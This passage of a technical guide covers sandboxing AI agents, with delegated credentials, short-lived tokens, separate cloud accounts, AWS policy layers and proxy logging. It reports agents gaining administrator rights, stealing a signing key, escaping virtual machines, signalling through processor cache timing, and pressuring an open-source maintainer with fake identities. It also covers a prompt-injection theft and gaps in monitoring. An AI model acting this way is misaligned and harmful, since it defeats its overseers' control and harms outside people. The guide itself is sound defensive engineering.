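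Some services offer only broad keys, so the proxy has to restrict how each sandbox can use them. Cloudflare's example for file storage puts the sandbox's identifier at the start of every file path, which confines each sandbox to its own files. The firm must write and test the code for such rules, and a mistake can expose everything the key permits. The rules are worth having, but a narrow credential is better where the service offers one.

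### Acting for a user

An engineer who asks the coding agent to fix a bug could lend it her own login. The agent would then have all her permissions, and the code host would record its actions under her name. If a branch were deleted, nobody could tell from those records whether she or the agent had done it. NIST finds that people commonly share credentials with agents, and sees the same problem when an agent runs on a laptop under the user's own account.

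Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing such impersonation with delegation, in which the agent proves what a user has authorised it to do while remaining identifiable as a separate party. The steps are:

1. The engineer signs in and starts the task.
2. An authorisation server checks her identity and the agent's, and issues a token that names both. OAuth's token exchange standard has a field for the acting party.
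3. The token lists the permissions for this task and expires soon.
4. The code host checks the permissions and records that the agent acted for the engineer.

The agent should receive only the permissions that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

permissions = user ∩ agent ∩ task

Suppose the engineer may change twelve repositories and deploy to production. The firm lets coding agents push to branches in any repository but never deploy, and the task involves only one repository. The agent can then push to branches in that repository and do nothing else. If the engineer loses access to the repository, the agent should lose it too.

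AWS also advises separating agent permissions from human ones. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identities or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. Delegation already combines the two, and it suits work that a person has requested. A run that starts on a schedule has no user to act for, so it needs its own identity and permissions, with a named employee responsible for it.

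Delegation is harder with chains of agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several parties within one task and hand work to subagents with permissions derived from its own. Each handover may remove permissions but should never add them, and the token should still identify the original user. If a service doesn't support delegation, the firm can give the agent a separate, restricted account there and have the proxy record the user behind each run.

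### Forty runs with one key or forty tokens

Suppose the firm starts 40 coding runs at once, each on a different repository and lasting 12 hours. It could give them all one key that works on all 40 repositories for 12 hours. Or it could give each run its own token that works on one repository for 15 minutes, and have a service outside the sandboxes renew it.

| | One shared key | 40 separate tokens |
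|---|---|---|
| Most that one stolen credential exposes | 40 repositories × 12 hours = 480 repository-hours | 1 repository × 0.25 hours = 0.25 repository-hours |
| Effect of revoking it | All 40 runs lose access | One run loses access |
| Runs that could have sent a suspicious request | 40 | 1 |
| Credentials to issue | 1 | About 40 every 15 minutes |

The exposure differs by a factor of 1,920, because the shorter lifetime reduces it by a factor of 48 and the narrower scope by a factor of 40. If each token opened all 40 repositories, only the factor of 48 would remain. An attacker who stayed in the sandbox and received every renewed token would have access to one repository for up to 12 hours, leaving only the factor of 40. Repository-hours measure the attacker's opportunity to do damage, not the damage itself. Copying a repository can take seconds, so 15 minutes may be enough.

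Sharing a key also means that a leak from any run exposes all 40 repositories. If each of the 40 runs independently has a 1% chance of leaking its credential, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The expected number of repositories exposed is therefore about 13 with the shared key, compared with 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 with separate tokens.

Revoking the shared key would interrupt 39 other runs, which gives the on-call engineer a reason to delay. With separate tokens, the engineer can revoke one without interrupting the other runs, though revocation may not take effect immediately. Many services verify a signed token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so a stolen token can keep working until its 15 minutes run out. The firm's proxy can block the token immediately, but only in requests that pass through the proxy.

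The same limit affects attribution. The proxy can distinguish between runs that share a key, but only for requests that pass through it. If someone steals the key and uses it from outside, only the service's own records show what they did, and if the key was shared, those records can't show which of the 40 sandboxes leaked it.

### The shared credential at OpenAI

OpenAI's package mirror used the first of these arrangements by design. OpenAI's timeline calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, but that credential also let agents write their messages. An operator should therefore test what a credential allows instead of trusting its label.

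On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in how the mirror renewed tokens to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but unauthorised access continued. On 9 July, the rebuilt mirror issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had presented no credential. Their later attempts to use these tokens to gain administrator rights failed, but agents eventually gained those rights by another route.

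Giving each run its own 15-minute token would probably not have prevented the takeover, because each run would still have had ordinary access, which the flaw turned into administrator access. Separate tokens would have made it easier to trace messages to particular runs and cut those runs off. Properly enforced read-only permissions would have done more to prevent the message board.

The agents also obtained the mirror's token-signing key, which let them create new administrator tokens at any time, however soon each token expired. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an earlier case, cited by NIST, in which foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. A firm that relies on short-lived tokens or workload identities has to keep the signing key on a system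 that neither the sandboxes nor the services they use can reach.

### What is adopted and what is still draft

A firm can build most of this with existing standards. NIST describes OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE (a specification for giving identities to running programs) as ready-to-use foundations, and several newer efforts as emerging.

| Work | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, with token exchange and DPoP | Limited access, delegation, protection against token theft | Published standards |
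| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs | Published specification, in use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a specific operation instead of a broad category | Published standard |
| WIMSE | Workload identity across several systems | In development |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Using a company sign-in to obtain access to another application | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying the user and the permitted scope through a chain of calls | In development |
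| NIST IR 8587 | Protecting tokens and signing keys | Final guidance |
| NIST's design tenets for agent identity | Principles for future systems | Blog post, not a standard |

NIST (2026) finalised IR 8587 on 15 September. According to Help Net Security, it covers token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the reuse of stolen tokens, for workloads as well as people. It is written mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. It focuses on tokens signed with a private key, so ordinary API keys fall outside its main scope.

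NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, published for comment in February. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that there were about 650 responses and that more people in the standards community want to extend existing standards than to replace them. Answering a separate NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the fine-grained control people expect over agents and identity systems that are still maturing.

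*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page at NIST's NCCoE, still lists the project as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI. The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example systems.

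Consumer services have the fewest established ways to identify agents. NIST says a business may be unable to tell a customer from their agent if the customer has shared a password, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is only beginning to work on credentials for agents. A firm that controls both its agents and its proxy doesn't have to wait for that work, but it should keep the token exchange in a separate component so that it can adopt a later standard without rebuilding the sandboxes.

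## Sorting work by risk and giving the riskier work its own cloud account

A narrow, short-lived token limits what one run can do with one service. It gives less protection if an agent takes over the machine that runs its sandbox or the software that issues the tokens, because both usually have broader permissions in the cloud account. The firm can prepare by identifying the workloads that are most likely to go wrong, or would do the most damage, and moving them to accounts that contain little else.

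### Four questions about each workload

Someone who knows the workload should answer four questions before its first run:

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Public material | One project's private files | Customer data, production secrets or model weights |
| What can it change? | Its own sandbox | Drafts that a person reviews | Production systems, or anything outside the firm |
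| Does it take in untrusted content? | Only material the firm wrote | Chosen libraries and repositories | Open web pages or messages from strangers |
| Are the model's safeguards on? | Yes | Relaxed for some approved tasks | Off, or nobody has tested the model |

The answers have to include what the agent can reach indirectly through other systems. An agent that is only allowed to push to a branch scores high on the second question, not medium, if a deployment pipeline automatically runs code from new branches with production credentials.

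Adding up the scores would make a workload with one high answer and three low ones look mild. It is safer to go by the worst answer and apply the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the safeguards are off, or the task is to attack computer systems, the workload belongs in a strict class. It gets its own account, with no direct or transitive internet access.
2. If any other answer is high, or some safeguards are relaxed, the workload gets its own account, and the proxy's rules depend on the task.
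3. Everything else can share an account for ordinary agent work, separate from production.

An agent that reads strangers' messages and also holds private data needs more than its own account, because an instruction planted in a message could make it send that data out. The firm can split the job between one agent that reads the messages and another that holds the data. The agent that reads the messages should pass on only fixed fields, such as a date or an order number, because a free-text summary could carry the planted instruction to the other agent.

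For the firm's three workloads, the answers are:

| Workload | Reads | Changes | Untrusted content | Safeguards | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Shared agent account |
| Research agent | Low | Low | High | Low | Own account |
| Cybersecurity evaluation | Low | Low | Low | High | Strict class |

The research agent's account is cheap to run because it should be nearly empty. The evaluation gets low scores on the first three questions only because its targets are simulated and it has no internet access. If either changed, those scores would be wrong.

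The launcher should look up each run's class and block any run that has none. Anthropic is building controls of this kind to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its rules for outside testers depend mainly on the fourth question. They apply in full to cybersecurity evaluations of models with reduced safeguards, but not to customers who use the safeguarded versions.

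### OpenAI's rules for high-risk work

Under its August 2026 plan, OpenAI uses technical controls to deny high-risk or untrusted workloads any direct or transitive internet access. These workloads can get web content only from a service that supplies cached copies, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may also use this service, and may have it fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves the individual case. The ban on transitive access matters most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct access either.

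OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for workloads that involve its Astra model or its cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work. It has rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Even a harmless task therefore falls under the strictest rules if Astra performs it. How capable the model is thus becomes a fifth question. Firms that test powerful models before their release should ask it too, but firms that only use public versions with their safeguards on have less reason to.

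OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for software that an agent could compromise through its output, such as the program that scores the agent's answers. That program therefore belongs in the same class as the agent.

OpenAI has since tightened its training rules. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October without live internet access. The agents instead browse an "offline world" of stored web pages. When OpenAI tested the new setup by having agents attack it, they escaped from virtual machines through flaws that the company says it has fixed. Agents also found a way to exchange messages by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

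No network rule covers that last channel. Separate cloud accounts don't necessarily close it either, because a provider may run virtual machines from different accounts on the same physical computer. The large providers rent dedicated machines for an extra charge, which may be worth it for work in the strict class.

### Ten runs on the live internet

When high-risk work has open internet access, agents can act outside the test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 122 runs, seven models tried to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

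| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

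AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to be switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but included no explicit rules on how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still broke the rules, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

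The table doesn't give reliable failure rates for the models. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. The other five models' clean record is also weak evidence, because if agents misbehaved independently in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁴) of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

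A separate cloud account would not have prevented any of the 19 actions, because the agents attacked only systems that didn't belong to AISI and never tried to break out of their virtual machines. The strict class therefore needs network rules to protect outsiders as well as a separate account to protect the firm from its agents.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Its staff will also have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A firm should reassess a workload's risk whenever its model, tools, credentials or data change.

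In response to the incident, OpenAI is also reviewing how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and assesses requests for internet access. It has promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for such work.

### Why an account is a stronger boundary than a role or a subnet

The firm could keep everything in one account and give the evaluation its own role with few permissions. This would work as long as every permission rule in the account was right. On AWS, a request within one account usually succeeds if either the sender's policy or the resource's policy allows it, while a request from another account needs both to allow it.

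Suppose an engineer carelessly gives the evaluation's role access to "all storage buckets". This can expose the production buckets if they are in the same account. With a separate account, the role can reach only the evaluation's own buckets unless someone on the production side has also granted it access, so exposing the production buckets would take two mistakes, usually by different people.

The difference is larger if an agent gains administrator rights. In a shared account, it could rewrite every role's permissions, including those that protect the production database. In a separate account, it would control one evaluation and whatever the firm had connected to it.

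A separate network segment, or subnet, limits traffic between machines. But firms manage most cloud resources through the provider's API, which checks the sender's credentials and doesn't normally check which subnet the request came from. If an agent can reach that API and has broad credentials, it can request a copy of a production database without connecting to the database server. It can also change the network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they created public load balancers in the company's cloud.

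A separate account also keeps a runaway agent from using up the production account's quotas, the provider's limits on how much a customer may use at once. If something goes wrong, the on-call engineer can block the whole account without working out which machines belong to the agent.

Google Cloud's projects and Azure's subscriptions offer similar but not identical protection. Both providers let a firm group these units, and a role granted on a group applies to everything in it. A project can therefore appear to have no outside users while an administrator of the group has full control of it. The strict class should have its own group, and the reviewer should check who has rights at the levels above each project or subscription.

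A firm's Azure subscriptions usually share a directory of users, called a tenant. The tenant's global administrators can give themselves access to every subscription in it. Putting the riskier work in a second tenant prevents this, but the firm then has to manage two sets of users.

### Rules from above the account

Grouping accounts also lets a firm set rules that an account's own administrators can't lift. The main AWS version is the service control policy, which limits what any identity in those accounts can do, including an account's root user, who otherwise has full control. The policy doesn't grant any permissions.

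For the strict class, the organisation policy should forbid:

- creating public addresses, internet gateways or public load balancers
- connecting the account's network to another one
- sharing disks, machine images or backups with other accounts
- creating permanent users or access keys
- using regions or services that the work doesn't need
- switching off logs or taking the account out of the organisation

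Google Cloud has ready-made constraints for some of these, such as a ban on external addresses for virtual machines. Azure Policy can block new resources whose configuration breaks a rule.

AWS's service control policies have two gaps. They don't apply to the management account at the top of the organisation, so no agent should run there. They also limit only the firm's own identities, so they don't apply to requests made with a key to an attacker's AWS account. A planted instruction could give the agent such a key, as the attack on Claude Cowork did with an Anthropic key.

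A data perimeter deals with this second gap. AWS uses the term for a set of rules under which only trusted identities can reach trusted resources, and only from expected networks. Each attempt below needs a different rule:

| Attempt | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| The firm's identity copies data to a stranger's bucket | An organisation policy that permits only the firm's own buckets |
| An agent on the firm's network uses a stranger's key to fill the stranger's bucket | A policy on the network's private connection to AWS that admits only the firm's identities |
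| A thief uses the firm's key from elsewhere to read the firm's bucket | A policy on the bucket that admits only the firm's networks |

The second rule works only if the private connection is the sole route to AWS, so the egress proxy has to block AWS's public addresses. Some exceptions are usually necessary, because AWS services rely on certain files stored in AWS-owned buckets.

Google Cloud offers a more unified version called VPC Service Controls. The administrator draws a service perimeter around a group of projects, and Google refuses requests to protected services that cross it, even if the sender has a valid credential. Azure's network security perimeter does a similar job for services such as storage and key vaults. Both have a trial mode that logs what the perimeter would block, which helps the administrator find legitimate traffic before it fails. Each perimeter covers only some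 of its provider's services, so the firm still needs an egress proxy for everything else.

### Working through one permission decision

AWS may consult several policies before it allows a request. Suppose that the software managing the firm's cybersecurity evaluation has a role that lets it start target machines and save results. The sandbox doesn't hold this role's credentials, but an agent that took over the managing software would get them. Four policies determine what the role can do:

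- The identity policy is the list of permissions on the role itself.
- The permission boundary caps what the identity policy can grant. The platform team sets it, so that project engineers can edit the role without giving it too much.
- The launcher supplies a session policy when it requests temporary credentials, which narrows them to one run.
- The organisation policy caps the whole account.

Of these four, only the identity policy can grant anything. AWS starts from a refusal and, for an ordinary request of this kind, requires permission from every layer:

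permitted = identity ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation

An explicit prohibition in any layer also overrides every permission in the others. The results for run 17 might be:

| Request | Identity policy | Permission boundary | Session policy | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a file in run 17's folder | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read run 18's folder | Allows | Allows | Not listed | Allows | Refused |
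| Delete the results bucket | Allows | Not listed | Not listed | Allows | Refused |
| Read a stored secret | Not listed | Allows | Allows | Allows | Refused |
| Start a target machine without a public address | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Start a target machine with a public address | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Refused |

The secret remains inaccessible because no policy grants access to it, even though three layers would permit the request. The machine with a public address is the more important case: the organisation policy blocks it even though someone has granted the permission and both caps inside the account allow it.

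An explicit prohibition in the session policy would have had the same effect, since AWS doesn't rank organisation policies above the others. The organisation policy is stronger because administrators of the account can't edit it. An agent with administrator rights in the account could rewrite the role, remove the boundary and start a session without limits. The second, third and fourth requests would then succeed, but the organisation policy would still block the last.

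Anyone auditing such a setup also has to read the policies on the resources. Within one account, a bucket's policy can grant access directly to a named session, and AWS then allows the request even if the identity policy, boundary and session policy don't list it. Explicit prohibitions and organisation policies still apply, so explicitly prohibiting anything the run must never do is safer than leaving it off a list of allowed actions. If the bucket is in the production account, the bucket's policy and the run's own policies must both allow the request.

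This example doesn't carry over exactly to Google Cloud and Azure, which add together all the roles an identity holds, including those inherited from higher levels of the resource hierarchy. Google checks separate deny policies before it checks what those roles allow. Google's organisation policies and Azure Policy mainly restrict how users may configure resources, rather than who may perform which action.

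### What joins separated accounts together again

Firms connect their accounts for good reasons, and each connection can undo some of the separation.

| Connection | How it joins the accounts | Remedy for the strict class |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between roles | A production role accepts any identity from the evaluation account | No production role trusts the account |
| Network peering | Machines in both accounts can connect by private address | The organisation policy forbids it |
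| Shared registry | An agent takes over the server, or plants software that production later installs | A read-only copy inside the account |
| Secret store | One store holds credentials for several accounts | A separate store with only this account's secrets |
| Deployment pipeline | One pipeline has rights everywhere and runs code from agents | A separate pipeline without rights in other accounts |
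| Administrators | One login controls every account | Separate logins with temporary rights |

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that the risk from shared services affects any system that runs code behind a list of allowed destinations, including the machines that build and test ordinary software. A firm that isolates its agents carefully may still have a build server with rights in every account.

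Several of these connections can fail together. In July 2026 one group of OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for a secret store, a cloud identity service and a build platform in a single run. Separate accounts that relied on those services would have given little protection.

When a firm creates an account through AWS Organizations, AWS by default adds a role that gives the management account full administrative control of the new account. This helps with recovery, but it also lets anyone who takes over the management account take over all the others. Few people should be able to log in to the management account, and those who can should use hardware security keys.

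Network peering can also give an attacker more reach than the configuration suggests. AWS doesn't route traffic from one network through a second to a third, but a compromised machine in the second network can relay it if it has access to the other two.

The operator can find these paths by extending the graph from the package mirror to whole accounts, with an arrow for every role, network link and shared service. Any chain of arrows from the evaluation to production needs to be fixed. Arrows in the other direction also matter, because a production program that collects the evaluation's results takes in files an agent wrote, and a flaw in the program that reads them could let the agent into production. A small program with no other rights should check the files first.

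### Creating, capping and deleting accounts

A template should create each account, because accounts that people set up by hand soon differ from one another. The order of the steps matters:

1. The launcher creates the account inside the strict group, so that the organisation policy applies before the account contains anything.
2. The template builds a network without an internet route, adds the proxy and the package snapshot, and sends logs to a separate log account.
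3. The launcher sets quotas and a budget, gives the account an owner and an expiry date, and checks that the restrictions work.
4. The evaluation runs. A separate program then checks the results and copies them out.
5. The launcher revokes the remaining credentials, deletes the resources and closes the account.

Cloud providers' budgets mostly send alerts rather than stop spending, and the billing data behind them can be hours old. Suppose a runaway agent starts 50 machines at $4 an hour each, and the billing data arrives ten hours late. The firm will have spent 50 × 4 × 10 = $2,000 before a $100 alert goes off. With a quota of five machines, it would have spent at most $200 in that time. So quotas are the better spending limit, though budgets can catch slower mistakes. Neither covers the model's own API if another company bills for it, so the proxy should cap those requests separately.

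Deleting accounts is slow too. AWS keeps a closed account suspended for 90 days before closing it permanently, and it limits how many accounts a firm can close within 30 days. This rules out creating a new account for each of several thousand runs. A more realistic approach is to give each project or evaluation its own account, and each run inside it a separate sandbox, network and role. A firm that wants more separation can keep a pool of accounts and wipe each one between uses, but as with the mirror's cache, wiping is less reliable than starting with a new one.

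Deleting a storage bucket on AWS can create a new risk, because another customer may be able to register its name. A forgotten script that still uses the name could then send data to the new owner's bucket or fetch files from it, so the firm should search for references to the name before deleting the bucket.

Each account also duplicates services. Suppose an account needs private connections to ten cloud services, each in two data centres, at one cent an hour per connection. That costs 10 × 2 × $0.01 × 730 ≈ $146 a month, or $2,920 for twenty accounts. The firm could share one set of connections for far less, but the accounts would then share a network again. That is reasonable for ordinary agent work, but the saving doesn't justify a shared network in the strict class.

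Quotas may cause more trouble than the bills. New accounts often start with low limits, especially for the specialised chips that run AI models, and an increase can take days. Idle chips in one account may not be available to another. Engineers also have to update every account when a rule changes, which is quick only if they have a good template.

Six accounts would be enough for the firm in the example: one each for management, production, logs, the coding agents, the research agent and the evaluation. A smaller firm whose only agent runs on another company's servers and holds no cloud credentials would gain little from separate accounts. It would do better to work on the agent's allowlist and access to the code host.

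Separating the work early is cheaper than moving it later. OpenAI had to move existing research into more secure environments after the July incident and reports "great cost and delays". Its engineers reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

### What AI developers say about their own accounts

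No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it puts higher-risk agent work in separate, restricted cloud accounts. OpenAI describes its new boundaries in terms of sandboxes, clusters and networks. It moved copies of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to "restricted storage", but hasn't said whether that storage is in a different account. Anthropic says it moved high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to "more robust isolation" and that its training and evaluation work has typically run in sandboxes isolated from production. AISI says virtual machines isolated its agents from the rest of its infrastructure.

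Any of these arrangements could include separate accounts, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they organise their clouds. But a builder can't cite an AI developer's experience as evidence that separate accounts work for agents. The case for separate accounts rests on cloud providers' general advice and how their permission checks work.

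## Deciding what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it

One of the firm's six cloud accounts holds only logs. After an incident, someone will use them to find out which run contacted a system, on whose behalf, what it sent and why the proxy allowed it. The logs need those details to be of much use, but copying everything the agents send would give attackers a reason to steal them.

### One record for each request

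The proxy should record every request it receives, including those it refuses. A record of the coding agent pushing a change to the code host might look like this:

| Field | Example | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2231 | The proxy takes it from the run's network and token, not from a header the agent can write |
| Identity | Coding agent, for engineer 114; credential 7f3a | A fingerprint of the credential, never the credential itself |
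| Time | 14:06:41.1 to 14:06:43.8 UTC | Both start and end, from a synchronised clock |
| Destination | The code host's name, IP address and port | The name alone doesn't show which machine answered |
| Operation | POST to the firm's repository, "git-receive-pack" | Available only if the proxy can read the request |
| Size | 4 MB sent, 2 KB received | Separate figures for each direction |
| Decision | Allowed; the server reported success | The proxy's decision and the server's response are different facts |
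| Rule applied | "Push to own repository", version 58 | The version matters because the allowlist changes |

The agent chooses the text in some fields, such as the path. The proxy should store each field separately and encode line breaks, or the agent could insert a line that looks like another record.

It is safer for the proxy to log each request twice, once before it forwards anything and once when the request ends, so that a run that crashes during an upload still leaves a record. If the proxy can't write to its log, it should refuse new requests. Otherwise an agent could fill the log's disk and then work unrecorded.

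### Joining the proxy log to two other records

The proxy log covers only network requests. The software around the model keeps a transcript of the user's request, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. The cloud provider's audit log (CloudTrail on AWS) records what each identity did to the firm's cloud resources.

| Record | What it adds | What it misses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The task and the agent's stated reasons | What a program did after a tool call started it |
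| Proxy log | Requests from every program in the sandbox | The reason for a request, and any traffic that bypassed the proxy |
| Cloud audit log | Use of the firm's identities from anywhere, including by a thief | Anything outside the firm's accounts, such as an upload with a stranger's key |

The launcher can give each run a number so that entries in the transcript, the proxy's log and the AWS audit log can be matched. It writes the number at the top of the transcript and registers it with the proxy. When the proxy obtains temporary AWS credentials for the run, it puts the number in the session name, which AWS copies into each audit entry. AWS also puts the same identifier in each response and its audit entry, so a proxy that reads responses can match the two exactly.

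Matching a request to a tool call is less exact. An investigator usually has to look for the call that was running at the time, which fails if the agent left a program running in the background. The operator also needs to check what the audit log includes. By default, CloudTrail records changes to a storage bucket's settings but not reads of individual files, which investigators often need to see.

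A firm may expect a fourth record from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches for attacks on its employees' computers. Anthropic found that the virtual machine confining Claude Cowork also shut this software out. The EDR software could detect Cowork only as a single process and could not inspect what happened inside it. Anthropic currently lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. The gap can prevent a purchase by customers whose compliance rules require them to monitor every computer. An operator could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent with root access there could switch it off. The proxy log is therefore more important for an agent in a virtual machine than for one that runs directly on a laptop.

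### Tracing a leaked file

Suppose the coding agents are allowed to read a bucket of test data where somebody once put a real list of customer addresses. On Friday the list appears on a public website, and someone has to find out whether an agent leaked it.

The investigator starts with the cloud audit log, because it lists everyone who read the file. That week there were two readers, runs 2231 and 2245. She then searches the proxy log for what each run sent afterwards. Run 2245 sent only small requests to the model's API. Run 2231 made the 4 MB push in the example above. The file is 12 MB, but Git compresses what it sends, so the sizes could fit. The transcript of run 2231 explains the rest:

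| Time (UTC) | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:08 | Transcript | The agent runs the project's tests |
| 14:02:10 | Cloud audit log | Run 2231 reads the customer list |
| 14:02:10 | Proxy log | Allowed download from the test bucket, 12 MB received |
| 14:06:40 | Transcript | The agent adds all new files to its change and pushes it |
| 14:06:41 | Proxy log | Allowed push to the firm's repository, 4 MB sent |

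A test script had saved a copy of the list in the project folder, and the agent accidentally included it in a push to the code host. The transcript alone would show passing tests and a routine push, because the script printed nothing about the file. The proxy log alone would show two permitted requests, and the audit log alone would show one permitted read. Even together, these records don't cover what happened to the file on the code host, so the investigator needs the code host's records to find out who copied it from the repository.

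Mismatches between the records can also point to a security problem. If the audit log contains a read by run 2231 that is missing from the proxy log, either someone used the run's credentials elsewhere or the sandbox has a network route that bypasses the proxy.

### Why a theft can look like an ordinary request

Every entry in that table describes a permitted action. When an attacker causes the leak, the log entries often do too, because the proxy records whether a request matched a rule, and the requests in a successful theft usually match one. In the attack on Claude Cowork, a log of destinations and results would have contained only a successful upload to Anthropic's API.

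The only unusual detail was that the key belonged to the attacker's account, so the record above includes a fingerprint of the credential. The fingerprint doesn't help if a planted instruction makes the agent use the firm's own account, for example to email a file through an approved mail tool. Logging full content might reveal the file, unless the agent encrypted it first.

After such a theft, the transcript may still contain the planted instruction, so Anthropic's conclusion that no signal remains is a little too strong. An investigator who suspects a particular run can read its transcript, but nothing marks that run as suspicious among thousands of others. Logs are much more useful for explaining an incident that someone has already noticed than for discovering one, so they can't replace narrow rules and credentials.

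### Metadata or full content

The fields in the first table are metadata, a description of each request without its body. The operator could also keep the bodies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the firm has 1,000 runs a day, each making 2,000 requests, and that a request produces 1 KB of metadata or 100 KB of content. That makes 2 million requests a day:

| Period | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
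| One day | 2 GB | 200 GB |
| 30 days | 60 GB | 6 TB |
| Six months (183 days) | 366 GB | 36.6 TB |

At an assumed price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, storing six months of records costs about $8 a month for metadata and $842 for content. Making them searchable may cost more. A log search service that charges $0.50 for each gigabyte it takes in would cost $365 a year for metadata and $36,500 for content.

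Much of the content is repetition, because with many model APIs the client resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2 KB, a run of 200 turns sends 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) KB, or about 40 MB, although the finished conversation takes up only 400 KB. The transcript already contains that conversation, so the proxy doesn't need to store the bodies of model requests.

A large firm could afford to store the full content of every request, but that log would collect source code, customer data and stray credentials from every run in one place, which is a stronger objection than the cost. Metadata is enough to answer most questions about which run did what. It doesn't show which file was sent, but the proxy can also record a checksum of each request body, which identifies a known file if the agent sent it unaltered.

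A reasonable compromise is to keep metadata for every request and content only where it is likely to matter. For the coding agent, that would be the content of requests that the proxy refused and of writes to services where strangers have accounts. The cybersecurity evaluation should keep all content, because the agents are dangerous and the targets contain no real people's data. For the research agent, even web addresses are sensitive, since a list of the pages it read could reveal which company the firm plans to buy.

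### Keeping secrets and privileged material out

The proxy should remove secrets before it writes a record, because otherwise every later copy would need the same cleaning. It should leave out headers that carry passwords, tokens or cookies, and remove secrets from web addresses, since some storage services issue links that contain a temporary credential. If the proxy adds credentials to requests, it should log each request before adding them. Any fingerprint of a secret should come from a keyed hash, a short code that nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, a thief could recover a weak password by hashing likely guesses.

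Automatic redaction looks for known patterns and misses secrets that the agent has encoded. The data company Snowflake deals with this in a system that uses AI models to review agents' sessions. The system replaces identities with aliases, redacts sensitive text, and scans the result again. If the second scan finds anything, the system withholds the whole session from the model. Authorised reviewers can still look up the real identities. A proxy log could use the same method, but records that fail the scan should go into a locked quarantine. Otherwise, an agent could keep its actions out of the log by adding something that looks like a password.

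Communications between a firm and its lawyers may be privileged, which means opponents in a lawsuit can't demand them. Careless sharing can weaken that protection. If the legal department uses an agent, the proxy should keep only metadata for the agent's runs, and any content should go to a store that only the legal team can open. The firm must also be able to suspend deletion when it expects a lawsuit, because the logs may be evidence.

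### When the log also monitors employees

Each record in the example identifies an engineer, even if only by number, and the transcript contains what she typed and when. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, covers any form of monitoring of people who work on an organisation's behalf. That probably includes a log that links agents to the people who started them.

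The ICO requires employers to identify a lawful basis for monitoring, document its purpose, choose the least intrusive means and tell workers about it. Consent is rarely a suitable basis because workers may feel unable to refuse. Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis, and it requires the employer to show that the purpose is legitimate, that the monitoring is necessary for it, and that workers' rights don't outweigh it. Employers have a good case on all three for security logging, but they can justify keeping metadata more easily than keeping every prompt.

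The ICO also says employers should not monitor "just in case". This conflicts with how investigators work, since they want to keep everything because nobody knows in advance which record will matter. The firm can resolve most of the conflict by stating a specific purpose, such as investigating security incidents that involve agents, and keeping only the records needed for it.

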